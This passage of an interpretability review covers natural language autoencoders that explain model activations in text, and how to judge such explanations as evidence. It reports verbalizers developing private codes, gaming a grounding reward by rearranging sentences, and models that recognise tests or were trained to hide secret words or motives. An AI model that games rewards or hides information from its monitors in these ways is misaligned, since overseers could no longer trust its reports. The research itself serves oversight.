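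| Method | Main points and details | Intent of request | Correct names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.54 | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.57 | 9% | 90% |
| UAV | 0.492 | 0.66 | 8% | 87% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.458 | 0.64 | 0% | 6% |
| AVPO after preference training | 0.608 | 0.77 | 3% | 10% |

AVPO rarely gets a name right, but it usually leaves the name out instead of inventing one. Its lead on ordinary texts is harder to interpret, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. AVPO still did best on the harmful requests, where a different model was the judge. Preference training also had drawbacks. In 28% of the recovered texts, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions. On the clinical summaries, accuracy at identifying the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same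 accuracy as a model that received no information about the patient.

AVPO gives users a better way to check what information about the input an activation retains. It doesn't test claims about what the model does with that information, because those claims can't be checked against the original text.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to pick out the activation. In their example, an explanation says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it reflects the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of these words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

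The toy vectors show the same problem. The description "a small animal" is enough to reconstruct the mouse's vector exactly. Adding "which the model will call dangerous" can leave the score perfect whether or not the added claim is true, because the reconstructor can ignore it.

A result in Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the objection. They trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. An explanation that just copied those tokens could therefore score about as well as some of the Claude autoencoders, although the comparison is rough because the models differ.

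Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from explanations usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only statements about the input text. Deleting false statements related to the text's topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a statement is to the right topic rather than to whether it is true.

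The objection applies to the reconstruction score, but not to every test of an explanation. The rhyme edit tested a prediction about what the model would write, and the prediction could have failed. Šekrst and Geld accept such tests, but point out that the results can fit several descriptions of the same activation. For example, the activation in the odd-number experiment might represent a belief about rewards or work more like an instruction in the prompt.

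They see a similar gap in the evidence that models recognise tests. Making prompts more realistic and steering the model away from recognising tests both tended to reduce the signs of recognition in the explanations. But the same could happen if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looked. This matters because people most want these explanations for hidden beliefs and motives, where independent evidence is hardest to get.

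### Private codes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depended on individual claims in the explanations. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations produced by a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, changed them one at a time to false alternatives, and repeated the reconstruction. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. The full explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded.

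This figure is a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter. When the activation was known to contain a particular topic, a related test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be closer to 7%, which is still low. Paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. The general topic therefore seems to account for most of the score.

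Dingeto also found false claims that the reconstruction did depend on, in experiments on small models trained on template stories where the correct value of every detail was known. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a green animal" for the mouse and "a blue animal" for the elephant, and the reconstructor learns that green means small and blue means large. The reconstruction is then perfect even though both descriptions are false. Dingeto calls such wording a private code.

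Private codes developed in all five standard training runs. To detect them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that hadn't trained alongside the verbalizer. The share of grounded claims in the coded parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still helped the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased their explanations or translated them into French. Those tests would catch a code based on exact wording or punctuation, but they could miss the codes Dingeto found, because a phrase like "a green animal" keeps its meaning when translated.

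When the verbalizer was rewarded for grounded claims, it raised its reward by rearranging sentences and showed no improvement on the independent check. Dingeto therefore proposes RECAP, a method that trains the target model instead. It adds small linear readouts during training that must predict chosen facts from the activation. This encourages the model to store those facts in a form that is easy to read.

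In the sandbox, explanations from new autoencoders trained on these models were almost always correct about the chosen facts, and no private codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the words that were in the text according to the explanations were actually there, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate probe was more reliable than the explanations, distinguishing true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. With 64 chosen words, any loss in ordinary language modelling performance was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 it was noticeable.

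RECAP works only for facts chosen in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. Its effect also fades within a few hundred steps of later training unless the readouts stay in place. The target model may store a chosen fact without using it. In one test, changing the stored facts hardly affected the model's behaviour. If a probe can already read the chosen facts, the generated sentences are mainly useful for suggesting what else to look for.

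### Rewarding true claims and training for longer

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations can reveal things that a model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B a text and asked for the author's age group or native language, or the period the text came from. They then asked the same questions but replaced the text with explanations of Qwen's activations. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost all 32 phrasings of the questions.

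This suggests that the activations contain knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers. Some of that knowledge might instead come from the verbalizer, which learned from summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result also depends on the model, since explanations would have less to add for Claude Opus 4.8, which was much more accurate than Qwen when it simply read the texts.

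To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored the accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 9. If the score is $s$, the verbalizer receives an extra reward of

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

so a 9 adds $\beta$, a 5 adds nothing and a 1 subtracts $\beta$. This substantially increased the share of checkable claims that were true. The main cost was that the explanations became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the activation. When they used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. One explanation, for example, described a text as a "Music listing involving release or artist context". The judge could check only claims about the text, so the reward gives no direct evidence that claims about the model's reasoning became more accurate.

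The explanations improved on every measure during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but further training had mixed effects. By round 500, they had become better at revealing secret words that researchers had trained models to hide, but worse at identifying when a text was written and at mentioning a plausible method behind the answer to a mathematics problem. How well they showed whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer hardly changed after round 100.

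The reconstruction reward kept rising throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced useful information with details that helped the reconstruction more. Someone choosing when to stop training should therefore test the abilities they need instead of relying on the FVE.

### Rules for using explanations as evidence

Šekrst and Geld propose that a claim about what an activation does should count as evidence only after a check that could have proved it wrong. They also want stricter checks where mistakes would be more costly. The experiments above suggest some practical rules:

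- **Sort the claims.** Separate statements about the input from statements about what the model is doing. A good reconstruction score gives little support to the second kind.
- **Measure the errors that can be measured.** Check statements about the input against the text and report how many are false. Šekrst and Geld recommend treating this rate as a minimum for the statements nobody can check.
- **Look for repetition.** Give more weight to themes that recur across neighbouring tokens than to a name or quotation that appears once.
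- **Change one claim at a time.** If replacing a claim with a false one doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. Repeat the test with a separately trained reconstructor to detect private codes.
- **Test a prediction on the target model.** Write down how its behaviour should change, edit the explanation, and add the resulting difference to the activation. Compare the effect with random directions and unrelated edits of the same size.
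- **Compare with someone who has only the transcript.** Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer.
- **Don't treat silence as proof of absence.** In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this. The choice of layer matters too. In the hidden-motive exercise, autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned the motive, although they often mentioned the habits it produced.
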